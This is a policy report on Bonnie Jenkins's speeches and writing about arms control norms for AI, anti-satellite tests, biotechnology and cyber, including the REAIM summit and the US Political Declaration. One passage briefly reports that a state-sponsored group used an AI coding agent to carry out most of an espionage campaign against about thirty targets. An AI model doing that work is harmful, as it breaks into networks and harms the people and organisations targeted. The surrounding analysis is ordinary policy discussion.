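# Bonnie Jenkins's speeches on emerging technologies and arms control norms

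## Jenkins's office and her case for arms control beyond treaties

Bonnie Denise Jenkins, an American lawyer and diplomat, became US Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security in July 2021 and left office in December 2024. In that post she ran the State Department's diplomacy on weapons. In speeches, testimony and one long essay, she argued for agreed norms and talks with rivals, alongside treaties, to address artificial intelligence (AI), space weapons, biotechnology and other new technologies.

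According to the American Academy of Diplomacy, Jenkins oversaw three State Department bureaus, which dealt with arms control and deterrence, nonproliferation, and political-military affairs. From May 2023 she also led the department's work on AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. She was the first African American to serve as an Under Secretary of State. From 1990 to 1998, years before she asked diplomats to look past treaties, she was a legal adviser at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, where she advised the delegations negotiating weapons treaties. Under President Obama she coordinated programs to keep nuclear, chemical and biological materials away from terrorists.

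Jenkins makes the argument most fully in *Revitalizing Arms Control*, an October 2023 essay for the Aspen Strategy Group, a US foreign policy forum. An early version appears in a June 2022 speech, the State Department's *Keynote Remarks at the 2022 UK PONI Annual Conference*. The Aspen Security Forum's *New Technologies and Old Treaties*, a July 2023 panel discussion, matters because others pressed her there. Two later texts are *Meeting the 21st Century's Security Challenges Together* (2024), a university speech in New Zealand, and her *Testimony Before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* (2024), on the future of arms control and deterrence. She produced all of these as a serving official, so they set out the Biden administration's policy and are poor evidence of what she thought in private.

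### The tools

Treaties are legally binding. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear weapons until it expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*. To verify that each was keeping the agreement, the two sides made eighteen inspection visits a year before the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, and Vladimir Putin halted access in 2023.

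A norm of responsible behaviour is a shared expectation, without legal force, about how states should act. The US tried to start one in April 2022 by promising not to destroy satellites with missiles launched from Earth.

A confidence-building measure makes a state's actions easier for others to understand. Anna Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, gives the example of advance notice of missile tests and space launches. Without it, a rival in a crisis could mistake preparations for a test for preparations to attack, and strike first. Risk reduction measures are meant to prevent war by accident, misreading or unintended escalation. They need not limit any weapon, and a state can take some of them alone. Péczeli suggests, for example, that nuclear powers add backups to their command and communication systems, so that a cyberattack is less likely to push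 a government into firing early.

Jenkins counts all of this as arms control. In the essay she defines it as "an approach to pursuing predictability and stability", and she includes joint statements, codes of conduct, crisis hotlines and information exchanges along with treaties. Péczeli, a senior fellow at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, uses a similarly broad definition. She traces her view to Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who in 1961 treated arms control and deterrence as working together to serve national security. Jenkins opens the essay by asking whether arms control is dead and answers that it is far from dead. Her broad definition supports that answer, because measures such as hotlines would still count as arms control even if every treaty were lost.

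### From the keynote to the essay

The UK Project on Nuclear Issues (PONI) conference is aimed at younger specialists in nuclear policy. Jenkins spoke there about four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and most of her speech covered long-standing issues: the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a successor to New START, the test ban, and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. In a short passage on newer ideas, she said there was "no single, elegant solution" to nuclear or other modern risks and that governments should try approaches they had not traditionally used, "such as codes of conduct and implementation of best practices". The only example she developed was the satellite pledge, then two months old.

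In the State Department text, Jenkins raises questions about military AI but does not answer them. She had visited Lawrence Livermore the month before, and she said her office was asking how armed forces can use AI responsibly or predictably and whether weapons with AI should be allowed to attack without a human's approval. It was also asking how AI affects strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power sees a reason to strike first, and what diplomacy can contribute.

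In the keynote, Jenkins also described an early form of what became her hardest problem, the blurred line between civilian and military technology. She said that because of China's policy of Military-Civil Fusion, which channels civilian technology and talent into the armed forces, exporters could no longer trust a Chinese buyer's assurance that a product was for peaceful use. In June 2022, then, she attributed the blurring mainly to Beijing, and the response she had in mind was vigilance over trade, research and investment. Sixteen months later, the essay attributes it to the technology itself, whoever owns it. The change is considerable because governments can try to counter a rival's policy with export controls, but they have far fewer ways to deal with a general property of software.

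By 2024 some of the tools Jenkins had mentioned in the keynote existed. In the New Zealand speech she said that solutions were "no longer just the traditional mechanisms", and reported that twenty-six states had subscribed to a code of conduct on export controls, meant to keep goods and software from those who would use them for serious human rights abuses.

### Three difficulties and three remedies

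The essay holds that emerging technologies change the problem of arms control in several ways, and Jenkins sets out three.

The first is pace, because new capabilities can surprise even their developers and diplomacy is slow. Jenkins says that states that write an agreement early risk getting "locked in" to an approach that fails to foresee how armed forces will use the technology, but that if they wait until the uses are clear, the technology may be too entrenched to negotiate away.

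In an October 2023 essay, Jenkins reassured readers that the AI systems of interest to armed forces were more like logistics and personnel software than chatbots that invent facts. That was a fair description then. But in November 2025, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) recounts the episode. Rules drafted in 2023 around logistics software and unreliable chatbots would not have covered an agent that breaks into networks.

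To address the pace of technological change, Jenkins proposed that the United States be open about how it adopts new technologies, as a model for others, and talk with other states to increase mutual understanding. She hoped this would "create space and time for diplomacy". The remedy is modest, since openness doesn't slow the technology down. But openness can reduce the guesswork about what one government is doing, which gives others less reason to rush. Her example is AUKUS, a partnership of close allies, whereas the states whose intentions most worried her office were Russia and China. In the same essay, she complains that China had refused confidence-building measures.

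The second difficulty is verification. AI is a general-purpose technology, so the same system can serve a hospital, a bank or an artillery unit. Much of the innovation happens in companies and open research communities that cross borders. Military uses that grow out of this civilian work may lack what Jenkins calls "fingerprints," the distinctive objects, materials or facilities that inspectors depend on to detect a weapon program.

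Her remedy here is to use new technology to help inspectors. The State Department was funding research on quantum sensing, which uses quantum-mechanical effects to make measurements, as an aid to future on-site inspections. It also wanted to see whether AI could help collect and analyse verification data. This may well be worth doing, but it doesn't address how to inspect the new technologies themselves. Péczeli distinguishes between emerging technologies as enablers of arms control and as subjects of it. A better sensor at a missile base is an enabler, but it wouldn't help an inspector find out how a rival's AI behaves. Jenkins partly concedes this gap. She presents these tools as help with "long-standing verification challenges", and for the new challenges she mentions only early conversations with industry and universities.

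Jenkins's third concern is complexity. AI systems may produce unintended results because of poor design, inadequate testing, or operators who don't understand what the systems can and can't do. She adds that these results can have second- and third-order effects on how leaders make decisions. She proposes establishing norms early, while the technologies are "still emerging and maturing". The main instrument for AI was the US-led Political Declaration on military AI of February 2023, which asks states, among other things, to train the people who use or approve such systems.

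This last pairing is the most convincing, for a reason Jenkins doesn't state. An army that fields a badly tested system endangers its own soldiers first, so it has a motive to follow a norm on testing even without inspections. The motive is weaker when restraint makes an army less effective in battle. If a drone that picks its own targets beats one that waits for an operator, a government that follows a norm in favour of waiting accepts a disadvantage and has to trust its rivals to follow the norm too.

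### Counting launchers and checking software

An agreement that covers software differs greatly from one that covers missile launchers. Suppose two states agree to keep no more than a hundred launchers each, and each gives the other a list of how many are at each base. Launchers are large enough for satellites to photograph, and inspectors choose a base at short notice, go there and count. If the list shows ten launchers and they find twelve, both sides can see the breach. Hiding a meaningful number of extra launchers takes factories, transport and crews, any of which may reveal them.

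Suppose the same two states agree that no armed drone may fire until a human operator approves the target. The inspectors find a drone with a camera, a radio and a processor. A drone that complies and one that doesn't can have identical parts, because the difference is in the code. The host probably won't show them the code, since a rival could use it to learn how to defeat the drone. Even if it does, the inspectors can't be sure that the drones will run that version in wartime, because the host can load another on the whole fleet after they leave. Reading the code also reveals little if the targeting part is a trained neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical values. The inspectors would have to test it, and tests cover only the situations that the testers think of.

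Dodge and Hochberg make the same point about general-purpose models. One model can draft documents for a lawyer, write phishing emails and help design proteins on the same day, "with no inspectable change in inventory".

The contrast has limits, because not every emerging technology is like software. Péczeli includes hypersonic weapons in the same broad class, and inspectors can count these fast missiles, which manoeuvre on the way to the target. New START already covered hypersonic gliders launched from intercontinental missiles, such as Russia's Avangard. Péczeli also sees room for a binding agreement under which Washington and Moscow would exchange ten-year plans for their missile-defence interceptors. Jenkins's second difficulty is about AI and similar enabling technologies, but the essay's umbrella term, "emerging and disruptive technologies", makes it sound more general.

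### Can any agreement keep up?

At the Aspen panel in July 2023, the moderator, David Sanger of *The New York Times*, asked Jenkins how anyone would verify an agreement to keep AI away from decisions about nuclear weapons. She said her department was funding work on verification with new technologies, but added, "We're not there yet." She gave this as one reason why traditional treaties could do only so much. Earlier in the session she had defended existing treaties, saying that the great majority of countries abide by the biological and chemical weapons conventions and that those conventions need to remain valid.

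Sanger then said that the negotiations he had covered before the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had taken about fifteen months, and he thought AI was moving so fast that it was "ridiculous" to think of a treaty process. Anja Manuel, the forum's executive director, disagreed, pointing out that nobody considers laws against theft pointless just because people still steal. Mark Esper, a secretary of defense under President Trump, was the last panelist to speak. He thought that whoever got advanced military AI first would dominate warfare for a time, that the United States needed to move faster, and that treaties and documents "won't be able to keep up". Jenkins did not respond before the session ended.

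On the same panel, Esper praised the five principles for the ethical use of AI that he had issued at the Pentagon in 2020, and he wanted a human involved in every nuclear decision. He objected to how long written agreements take. On Jenkins's premises, one could reply that this is why she wanted norms, since a non-binding text needs no ratification and its sponsors can rewrite it. The Political Declaration went from launch to revised version in nine months. But dropping the legal form doesn't by itself make agreement quick. According to the Aspen Security Forum transcript, Esper's principles took eighteen months, longer by Sanger's count than the Iran talks, even though they bound only one department of one government.

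Péczeli writes that informal measures are faster to negotiate, cheaper and easier to adjust than treaties, but she sees three drawbacks. They usually lack verification, so a state that suspects cheating may have to expose its intelligence methods to make the accusation. They create no legal duty, which makes it harder to rally allies behind sanctions. A government can also drop them overnight. She favors binding limits for what inspectors can count and political commitments for most of AI and cyber operations.

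Péczeli's larger disagreement with the essay is over the main obstacle to arms control. Jenkins gives technology and geopolitics roughly equal weight, while Péczeli concludes that "the primary problems are still political": the major powers don't trust each other, and few governments want to negotiate limits on technologies that they hope will give them an edge. She judges that the conditions for arms control have been largely missing for fifteen years. If she is right, perfect verification of AI would not bring an agreement much closer. She expects Russia and China to stay away while they believe they can outcompete the United States, so she wants Washington to build up its own strength while it keeps offering talks. The essay contains little about that kind of leverage, beyond the countermeasures meant to bring Russia back into New START.

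Péczeli also draws a lesson from the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, where the great powers limited their battleships after tight budgets had already cut their building programs. Her lesson is that the easiest things to ban are those that states have already decided to do without, and she lists the satellite tests among her American examples. She still thinks such promises are worth codifying, because they stigmatize the behaviour and may discourage others. But her argument suggests that a successful norm is weaker evidence than it seems that states will give up something they want.

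Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, and Hochberg, a physicist and founder of semiconductor companies, go much further. In their July 2026 article, they argue that the "count-and-cap" method of arms control doesn't fit AI, that China would sign an agreement and cheat while American law held the United States to it, and that Washington should instead deny its rivals chips and chip-making tools. (They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote their section on the state of AI, which includes the passage on verification.) Jenkins had accepted much of their technical premise three years earlier, but she concluded that agreements should rely less on inspection, not that they are a trap. The warning about one-sided compliance is a serious objection to a cap on computing power. It is a much weaker objection to a promise to test systems and train operators, because the side that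 cheats on such a promise mostly harms itself.

Their own policy also suggests that governments might be able to check chips, because they are physical objects. Export controls work only if someone knows where the chips are and who is using them. Dodge and Hochberg admit that enforcement currently has gaps. A Reuters review of public tenders found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. A treaty on AI computing would face the same gaps. Some specialists want to build the missing verification tools. In a June 2026 podcast from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), *We Need AI Treaties. This Is How We Get Them*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress and Janet Egan of CNAS discussed what technology this would require and why it is hard to build. Three years after Jenkins's "not there yet", advocates of such treaties were still discussing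 technology that had yet to be developed.

### Since leaving office

Jenkins joined the full-time faculty of George Washington University on 1 January 2025, according to The GW Hatchet's *Former State Department arms security official talks diplomacy, representation* (2025), a report on a talk she gave there about her career. The Arms Control Association's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) program lists her among the association's directors.

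In March 2026, Under Secretary Thomas DiNanno told senators that Jenkins's old office now included a "newly established Bureau of Emerging Threats" (DiNanno, 2026). In Geneva, the day after New START expired, he had criticised the treaty for leaving out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and said that President Trump wanted a better agreement (Arms Control Today, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

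Less than six weeks later, on 16 March 2026, Jenkins lectured at the University of Georgia. The Dean Rusk International Law Center's *Ambassador Bonnie Jenkins presents "The Erosion of Arms Control"* describes her subject as the role of norms and international law in upholding and rebuilding the world order. In 2023, she had written about updating arms control tools, with New START damaged but still worth saving. By the time of the lecture, the treaty was no longer in force, so Russia could not be brought back to it.

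## Space, biotechnology and cyber in her speeches

Space was Jenkins's fullest example of how a norm could work. In her May 2024 Senate testimony, *The Future of Arms Control and Deterrence*, Jenkins (2024) described how the United States had made a promise about its own missile tests and then gathered support for it at the United Nations. She said the administration was "applying a similar approach" to military AI, so any weaknesses in the space example matter for other technologies too.

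### What an anti-satellite test does

A direct-ascent anti-satellite weapon is a missile launched from Earth to strike a satellite. In a destructive test, a state hits one of its own satellites, leaving fragments in orbit that move fast enough to wreck other spacecraft. Four states (the United States, Russia, China and India) have conducted such tests, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Focus Issue*, a briefing for American officials. China's test in January 2007 created more than 3,500 pieces large enough to track. Over 2,500 of them were still in orbit eighteen years later, and nobody has a way to remove them.

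Debris from an anti-satellite test threatens the state that conducted it as much as any other. When Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in November 2021, seven people aboard the International Space Station sheltered in their capsules, according to the Lowy Institute's October 2026 commentary *Golden Dome*. In June 2022, the station had to move to avoid debris from the same test.

A state can't hide such a test. Radars and telescopes already track objects in orbit, so their operators see a satellite break into fragments. US Space Command counted more than 1,500 pieces on the day of the Russian test. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) quotes American tweets that announced the US pledge and called it "verifiable and attributable by many parties". The norm therefore avoids most of the verification problem that agreements on software face, because nobody has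 to enter a Russian base or read code to find out whether Russia has broken it.

### One pledge, 155 votes

On 18 April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite missile tests. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2022) adds that Washington wanted to make this "a new international norm for responsible behavior in space".

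The promise is worded narrowly. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that it would not entirely rule out developing the weapons. A government can keep the promise and still build the missile, test it without destroying anything, and use it in a war.

The promise also required little sacrifice from the United States. Its last destructive test was in 2008, when it used a missile-defence interceptor, and it still tests interceptors against ballistic missile targets. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026), Matt Korda and Nivedita Raju explain that interceptors and anti-satellite missiles need the same rocket motors, guidance and industrial base, and that a satellite can be the easier target because it follows a predictable path. A state with good missile defences can therefore give up destructive tests without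 losing much of its ability to destroy satellites.

In December 2022, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling on all states to make the same commitment. The vote was 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Multilateral Space Security Initiatives* (2023). Russia and China voted against it.

At the Aspen panel in July 2023, Jenkins said that 155 countries had "signed on", which overstated their commitment. They had voted for a resolution saying that governments should make a pledge, but most had not made the pledge about their own missiles. Hyerin Kim, a South Korean diplomat quoted by SpaceNews, said she understood that countries that had not pledged needed time to review what a commitment would mean at home. Jenkins was more careful in the Senate ten months later, saying that 155 countries had supported the resolution and that 37 besides the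 United States had made national commitments.

That second figure has hardly changed. The total was 37 countries in October 2023, including every member of the European Union, according to an industry statement from the Secure World Foundation (2024). The foundation's latest dated count, from November 2024, is 38, including the United States. In October 2026 the Lowy Institute commentary still gave the number as "about three dozen". Roughly one country has pledged for every four that voted yes, although most of the rest have no such missile and would give up nothing by pledging.

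Whether the pledge binds the United States is less clear than Jenkins's language of norms implies. The Outer Space Institute's *Statement on the US Destructive ASAT Missile Test Ban* (2022) argues that a clear and specific declaration by someone with authority to speak for a state creates a legal duty towards all other states. If so, Harris's declaration is legally binding. The Lowy Institute commentary argues that, in practice, any administration can drop the pledge because Congress has never put it into law. Senator Dianne Feinstein and Representative Ted Lieu introduced resolutions supporting the UN vote in December 2022, but the resolutions lapsed with that Congress. Congress had already legislated on such tests in 1985, when it barred American tests against objects in space for as long as Moscow refrained from testing. A year later, Ronald Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the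 ban.

### The dispute over a treaty

Russia and China have instead spent years promoting a joint draft treaty that would ban placing weapons in space and using force against objects there. In October 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told the UN committee on disarmament that voluntary rules had proved unable to stop the weaponisation of space, according to Xinhua's *中国裁军大使呼吁防止外空军备竞赛和武器化* (2026). Russia urged UN members to accept legal obligations not to place any weapons in space, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия предлагает ООН принять обязательства о неразмещении оружия в космосе* (2026).

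According to *Space security governance*, a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook (Raju 2026), Washington has long objected that the draft doesn't define a weapon in space comprehensively, leaves out some of the threats to satellites, and has no robust way to check compliance. Such a weapon is hard to define. Raju gives the example of a spacecraft with a robotic arm for clearing debris, which could also use the arm to damage a rival's satellite. Under a ban on weapons in orbit, whether that spacecraft counted as a weapon would have to depend on what its owner intended to do with it.

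In the Senate testimony Jenkins was blunter, contrasting American policy with "hypocritical proposals and dangerous behavior from Russia and the PRC". She said that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear device, which would violate the 1967 Outer Space Treaty if Russia put it in orbit, and that Russia had vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. President Putin had denied any plan to deploy them, but Jenkins argued that Russia would not have used its veto if that were true. That inference is shaky, since Russia might veto an American text to deny the United States a diplomatic success. But the charge of hypocrisy has other support. Russia has campaigned since 2004 for states to promise not to be the first to place weapons in space. According to the Secure World Foundation, the Soviet Union put more than a dozen there between 1963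 and 1982, and there is evidence that Russia may have tested more since 2017.

Russia's campaign also complicates Jenkins's case if the number of pledges measures a norm's success. By October 2025, 37 countries had made the no-first-placement promise, almost exactly as many as had made the American one.

American diplomats also had a tactical reason to favour norms. The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* recounts that the United States used to oppose the Russian-Chinese draft without offering an alternative, which often left it on the defensive in UN votes. Talking about behaviour instead of which objects count as weapons gave it a proposal of its own.

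Several US allies saw voluntary norms and a treaty as compatible. In the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 17th meeting* (2023), Canada's delegate called the division between the two "false" and said that widely adopted norms could later become law. Italy's delegate made a similar point, and France's said that work on responsible behaviour could help prepare binding agreements. Ireland wanted legally binding rules eventually and thought voluntary measures were the practical place to start. Jenkins's definition of arms control is consistent with this position, but her Senate testimony presents the two sides' proposals as competing alternatives.

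The Trump administration kept Jenkins's preference for voluntary measures and repeated some of her wording. In October 2025 the United States (2025) told the same committee that proposals for binding instruments were "unverifiable, hypocritical, and must be rejected", and it called for non-binding measures that would not constrain "freedom to operate in outer space". The statement does not mention the missile-test pledge. That autumn the United States and Israel were the only states to vote against the annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space. Washington opposed the resolution because it refers to the Russian-Chinese draft.

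Since then both powers have moved towards the weapons the draft treaty covers. President Trump's Golden Dome missile-defence plan includes orbital interceptors. In July 2026 an American delegate offered a UN working group seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space, none of which mentioned the test pledge. About two months later, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons". According to Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026), Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, said in December that China had used a weapon from space for the first time and had tried to conceal it.

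Concealment is a greater danger with these weapons than with the missile tests Jenkins wanted to stop, because a satellite can disable its neighbour without scattering debris, and outsiders may not know what it was built to do. At the July talks, some states still argued for a ban on destructive tests, even a binding one, while others replied that such a ban would not cover weapons based in space. According to the Lowy Institute commentary, each side offers binding rules only where it gives up little it values. Péczeli draws a similar lesson from the battleship limits of the 1920s.

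### Biotechnology

Jenkins started from the opposite position in biotechnology, where states already had a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no system for verifying that members comply. States spent years negotiating one, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

In *Remarks to the 2021 Biological Weapons Convention Meeting of States Parties*, Jenkins (2021) told the members in Geneva that efforts to strengthen the convention had been "treading water" for two decades. She said some states still had biological weapons programs, and the spread of scientific tools was gradually making such weapons easier to develop. She called the COVID-19 pandemic a wake-up call, but said the disease did not result from a biological weapon.

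She asked the convention's next review conference to take some practical steps immediately: prepare the help that members owe a state endangered by a biological attack, set up a voluntary fund for technical cooperation, create a body to review advances in science, and give the convention's small secretariat the staff to support this work. She also asked it to establish a group of experts to examine harder matters, including transparency and "assurance of compliance". The State Department would assign a senior official to the effort.

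Jenkins did not use the word "verification" in these remarks. She said that the experts could build on earlier approaches but that "our efforts should not be defined by them", which left the United States free to discuss compliance without returning to the draft it had rejected. This caution probably helped the review conference agree in late 2022 to create a working group whose subjects included compliance and verification, though it is much easier for states to agree to discuss verification than to accept a right to inspect laboratories.

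Jenkins also did not propose a new norm to stand in for the missing inspections. The convention's members had already renounced biological weapons in law, so another promise would have added little. The convention lacked evidence that they were complying.

### Cyber

Cyber operations are nearly absent from the official texts where one would expect them. In her February testimony to the House, *AUKUS Implementation and Challenges to International Security and Arms Control*, Jenkins (2024) listed AI, biotechnology, quantum technology and advanced computing as the critical and emerging technologies her office was watching, but did not list cyber. Her Senate testimony three months later never mentions cyber, though it has sections on space and emerging technology.

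In *Conference on Disarmament Opens High-Level Segment*, UN Geneva's summary of speeches from February 2023, Jenkins warns of competition in "new domains" without naming cyberspace. That same morning, Germany's foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, called for negotiated rules of responsible behaviour to protect security in cyberspace, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, listed work on cyberspace among the field's recent advances. Jenkins's omission needs explaining because rules of responsible behaviour were her favoured tool.

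The most likely explanation for her silence is the State Department's division of labour. A separate Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, led by Nathaniel Fick, handled cyber diplomacy, which was outside Jenkins's three bureaus. The witness list for the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Protecting Emerging Technologies for Peace and Stability in the Indo-Pacific* reflects this division, as it includes both Fick and C.S. Eliot Kang, who ran the nonproliferation bureau under Jenkins. This explanation is an inference, since Jenkins does not give a reason herself, but it makes her silence weak evidence that she thought norms unsuitable for cyber operations.

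### How far the space example carries over

The satellite norm relies on outsiders being able to see a test and trace it to whoever carried it out. The Secure World Foundation contrasts destructive missile tests, which are "immediately attributable", with jamming and cyberattacks. An intruder can route a cyberattack through computers in other countries, and the victim may not notice for months. Violations can be even harder to identify in biology, where a laboratory growing a pathogen for a vaccine may look much like one growing it for a weapon. When people fall ill, investigators first have to establish whether the outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate.

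The danger that space debris poses to every country has a closer parallel in biology than in cyber. An infectious agent can spread back to the country that released it, much as debris can hit the satellites of the state that created it, so even hostile governments have some reason for restraint. They usually have no such reason to avoid cyber espionage. Governments also spy this way all the time, whereas the United States had gone fourteen years without a destructive anti-satellite test when it promised to stop. A cyber promise that required as little change would have to be narrow, perhaps a pledge not to hack hospitals, and a government that wanted to enforce it would still have to show who was responsible for an attack.

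## Norms for military AI and the REAIM summits

Jenkins applied the approach of the satellite pledge to military AI in a speech in The Hague on 16 February 2023. She was speaking at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands organised with South Korea. According to the Associated Press's *U.S. launches artificial intelligence military use initiative* (2023), she said that governments had "an obligation to create strong norms of responsible behavior" and should keep in mind that military uses of AI "will undoubtedly change in the coming years". In a later essay, she described the risk here as getting "locked in". Reuters reported that she invited "all states to join us in implementing international norms".

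She also said that the United States approached military AI "from the perspective of responsible speed". *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in the American Journal of International Law, quotes her explaining that efforts to gain the benefits of AI had to go along with safe behaviour and respect for the laws of war. She was not asking anyone to slow down or give up a weapon, whereas in the satellite pledge Washington had promised to stop an activity.

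### Two documents in The Hague

Fifty-seven states, including China and the United States, supported the summit's joint text, the Call to Action, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. The Associated Press put the number at 60. The organisers had not invited Russia. India, Brazil and South Africa attended but did not endorse the text. Supporters agreed to keep talking, share good practices and encourage each other to write national strategies for military AI, so a government could endorse the text without changing what its armed forces did. The Government of the Netherlands also announced a Global Commission to work out how to define military AI and what governing it would require.

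At the end of the summit, Jenkins launched the Political Declaration, an American document listing twelve practices for armed forces to follow. She said that the summit had inspired the United States and that the declaration could become "a focal point for international cooperation". It would remain a US text for the time being, but the United States would keep seeking comments from other governments.

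Just Security points out that neither the Call to Action nor Jenkins's list of practices refers to the other. This matters most for China, which had agreed to discuss military AI but not to adopt her practices. Its ambassador, Tan Jian, told the summit that China had sent the UN two papers of its own on regulating military AI. China's endorsement of the Call to Action is therefore weak evidence that it would have accepted Jenkins's norms.

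### The practices

The declaration took its lasting form in November 2023, with ten measures. Steene and Jenks (2023) comment on each one in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped develop the text, and Jenks advises the US Army's top lawyer on the law of war. They say they want to promote the declaration, and they stress that it covers weapons, intelligence analysis, software that advises commanders, and even payroll and promotions.

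Suppose an army buys software that picks out armoured vehicles in drone video. Under the declaration, the army should first give the software an explicit, well-defined use, such as finding tanks in open country, and have engineers design it for that. Steene and Jenks argue that the vaguer the purpose, the greater the chance that a system will do something nobody intended. The army should then test the software rigorously within that use and keep testing it while it is in service. Good results in a desert would not justify relying on it in a town. If the software keeps learning after delivery, the army should monitor it to check that updates have not weakened its safety features.

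The people who operate the software, and the commanders who approve its use, need training in what it can and can't do. The training is meant to counter automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too much and approving whatever it recommends.

Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems whose failure would have grave consequences. The American model is a Pentagon directive that, with some exceptions, requires senior review before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins and again before troops receive it. This is presumably meant to keep the program office that wants the weapon from making those decisions itself. Finally, the army needs to be able to notice when a system malfunctions, for example by marking buses as tanks, and switch it off at once.

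Other measures deal with legal reviews, unintended bias and record-keeping. Under the record-keeping measure, a state's own defence staff should be able to audit how engineers built a system and what data they used. Steene and Jenks make clear that nobody outside that state's defence establishment need be able to do so, which leaves the declaration far from an inspection regime. Endorsing states promise to release "appropriate information" about how they are carrying out the measures, but each decides for itself what is appropriate. Unlike the breakup of a satellite, an army's failure to carry out its tests is not visible to outsiders.

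The measure on well-defined uses is harder to apply to general-purpose AI models, because testing a model for only one stated use will miss much of what it might do.

### From twelve to ten

The State Department had no endorsements to announce for more than eight months. The journal article, published on 30 October 2023, reported that Washington had still not named any endorsing states. Two days later, Vice President Harris announced 32 endorsing states.

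The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) changed between February and November. The November version omits a commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The February version also called for "appropriate levels of human judgement" over AI systems, according to Just Security's summary. The ten measures in the November version ask instead that personnel exercise "appropriate care" and that training equip them to make "context-informed judgments". The new version is broader in one respect. The February version opened by requiring that the use of AI in armed conflict follow humanitarian law, and the November introduction adds that all military use of AI must comply with international law.

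The softer wording may have brought in the signatures, and Jenkins had promised to take comments. But the State Department could also have waited to make its announcement until it had a respectable number of signatories.

The number of endorsing states then rose quickly and levelled off. It was 47 in November 2023, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. Jenkins reported 52 in her New Zealand speech in March 2024. Later that month, the State Department held the first meeting of endorsing states, which by then numbered 54, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The states planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. Jenkins told the Senate in May that there were 55 endorsing states, and in October the U.S. Defense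 Department said there were "almost 60".

In the autumn of 2023, Jenkins said in VOA's *The Road to Responsible AI in the Military Arena* that the more countries adopt the principles, "the more we can make it a real norm for all countries". This is less plausible for military AI, because countries' capabilities are very uneven. The U.S. State Department named 45 partners when it began implementing the declaration in November, and 33 of them were European. China, Russia, India and Israel were not on the list. Neither was Ukraine, whose digital minister had told the Associated Press that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". In New Zealand, Jenkins described the 52 endorsers as "diverse" and "cross-regional", with some justification, since they included Malawi, Morocco and Singapore, but most of the governments that worried her office had made no commitment.

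### Norms or a treaty

Governments were already arguing about autonomous weapons when the declaration appeared. In 2016 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of arms, set up a group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons. These weapons can select and attack targets without a human decision, though governments have never agreed on an exact definition. A clear majority of states wanted binding rules, but the United States did not. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

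Within hours of Jenkins's announcement, Ousman Noor of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty, called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". He saw it as an attempt to undermine work on the treaty. A week later, Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument.

The critics were right that the declaration prohibits no weapon. A government could define the purpose of a drone that chooses its own targets, test it, put it through senior review, train its operators and send it into battle while following all ten measures. Existing law, including the duty not to attack civilians, would still apply, as it did before the declaration.

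In March 2023 the State Department answered written questions from Breaking Defense, a defence news site. It said that the declaration was separate from the Geneva talks but complemented them, because it covered all military AI and not just weapons. It also said that this was "not the right time" for a treaty. Governments still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what problem they were trying to solve, the department said, and it would be irresponsible to begin a negotiation "that is likely to fail". It thought it better to work out what the existing laws of war required of autonomous weapons. The United States and several allies had proposed a text for this, and the department urged supporters of a treaty to back it, even if only as a step towards what they wanted.

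The confusion over definitions was real, but governments often settle definitions by negotiating. The United States was also one of the states withholding agreement, so its prediction of failure partly reflected what it intended to do.

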